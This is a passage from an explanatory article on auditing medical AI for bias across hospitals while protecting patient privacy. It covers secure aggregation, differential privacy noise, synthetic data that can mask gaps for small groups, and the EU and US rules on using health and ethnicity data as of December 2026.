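The random numbers cancel out, so the total is correct even though nobody has seen another hospital's count. Real systems use much larger random numbers. This method would solve the problem of the ten hospitals above, as long as they all record race and diagnosis the same way.

The method protects the inputs but not the result. If two of three hospitals share their counts with each other, they can subtract them from the total to get the third hospital's count. Someone who runs the audit twice, once with a certain patient and once without, can also learn that patient's result. Encrypting data during training has a similar limit. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues point out in the Aachen study that the finished model's predictions still reveal what it learned.

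Auditors can reduce this risk by adding differentially private noise to the counts. Suppose each hospital publishes two noisy counts with ε = 1, one of Asian patients whose disease its model missed and one of those whose disease it found. If the true counts are 9 missed and 21 found, the noise adds an error of about 3.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) to the miss rate. Chance already causes an error of 8.4 points in a group of 30. Across ten such hospitals, the noise would add only 1.1 points of error to the combined rate, compared with 2.6 from chance, so the combined rate would be much more informative than a blank cell. At ε = 0.1, however, the noise would add an error of about 36 points to a single hospital's rate, making it useless.

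### Synthetic data

Developers can also train software on real patient records to generate artificial ones, and share those. Without a formal privacy guarantee, the artificial records may still reveal something about the real ones, but adding the guarantee makes them less accurate. Mohammadi and colleagues cite work by Chin-Cheong and colleagues on artificial health records, in which AUROC fell from 0.80 without privacy protection to 0.66 at ε = 1. Suleymanov and colleagues cite Bullwinkel and colleagues, who found that private synthetic data can preserve overall accuracy but often makes results less fair for minorities.

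In an audit, synthetic data can hide a model's poor performance on a small group. Suppose a model misses disease in 9 of a hospital's 30 ill Asian patients because the disease looks unusual in those nine. A generator trained with privacy protection can learn little from nine people, so its synthetic Asian patients will probably look more like everyone else. The model will then find their disease more often, and the audit will show a smaller gap between Asian patients and others than really exists. Synthetic records are useful for testing audit software, but measuring how often a model misses disease requires data from real patients.

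### The law in December 2026

| Rule | Key date | Effect on audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU: Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Since May 2018 | Restricts the use of health and ethnicity data |
| EU: Article 4a of the AI Act, which extends the permission in the original Article 10(5) | Since 27 July 2026 | Permits the use of such data to detect and correct bias |
| EU: duties for high-risk systems in the AI Act | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Require developers to check their data for bias |
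| US: Section 1557 rule on decision support tools | Compliance date 1 May 2025 | Requires hospitals to look for tools that use race, sex or age |
| US: FDA draft guidance on AI devices | January 2025 | Recommends reporting results by group |

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of data on health or on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or research with safeguards. It doesn't list age or sex, so an auditor who may already use the health data can compare patients by age or sex more easily than by race or ethnicity. Auditors can't avoid the ban by inferring ethnicity, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that it also covers data that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

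The AI Act's original Article 10(5) let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, extends this permission beyond high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must also limit re-use of the data, keep it secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

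The deletion rule protects patients but could make long-term monitoring of a model harder, because a gap can return after the data are gone. Article 10(5) also originally barred developers from passing the data to other parties, and a condition like that could prevent them from using a trusted third party. The permission also doesn't help if nobody recorded ethnicity.

The amendments also delayed the duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to check training data for bias. Systems on the Act's list, which includes emergency triage, have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, which generally include medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). As of December 2026, the AI Act therefore permits developers to use ethnicity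 data to look for bias but does not yet require them to check for it.

In the US, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommends that makers of AI devices report performance by sex, age, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance isn't binding, even in final form. A 2024 HHS rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits hospitals and other health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through patient care decision support tools, which include AI models. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

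The rule does not require a hospital to measure error rates by group. A hospital searching for tools with an input labelled "race" could also overlook a model that uses only X-rays, even though neural networks can recognise race from X-rays.
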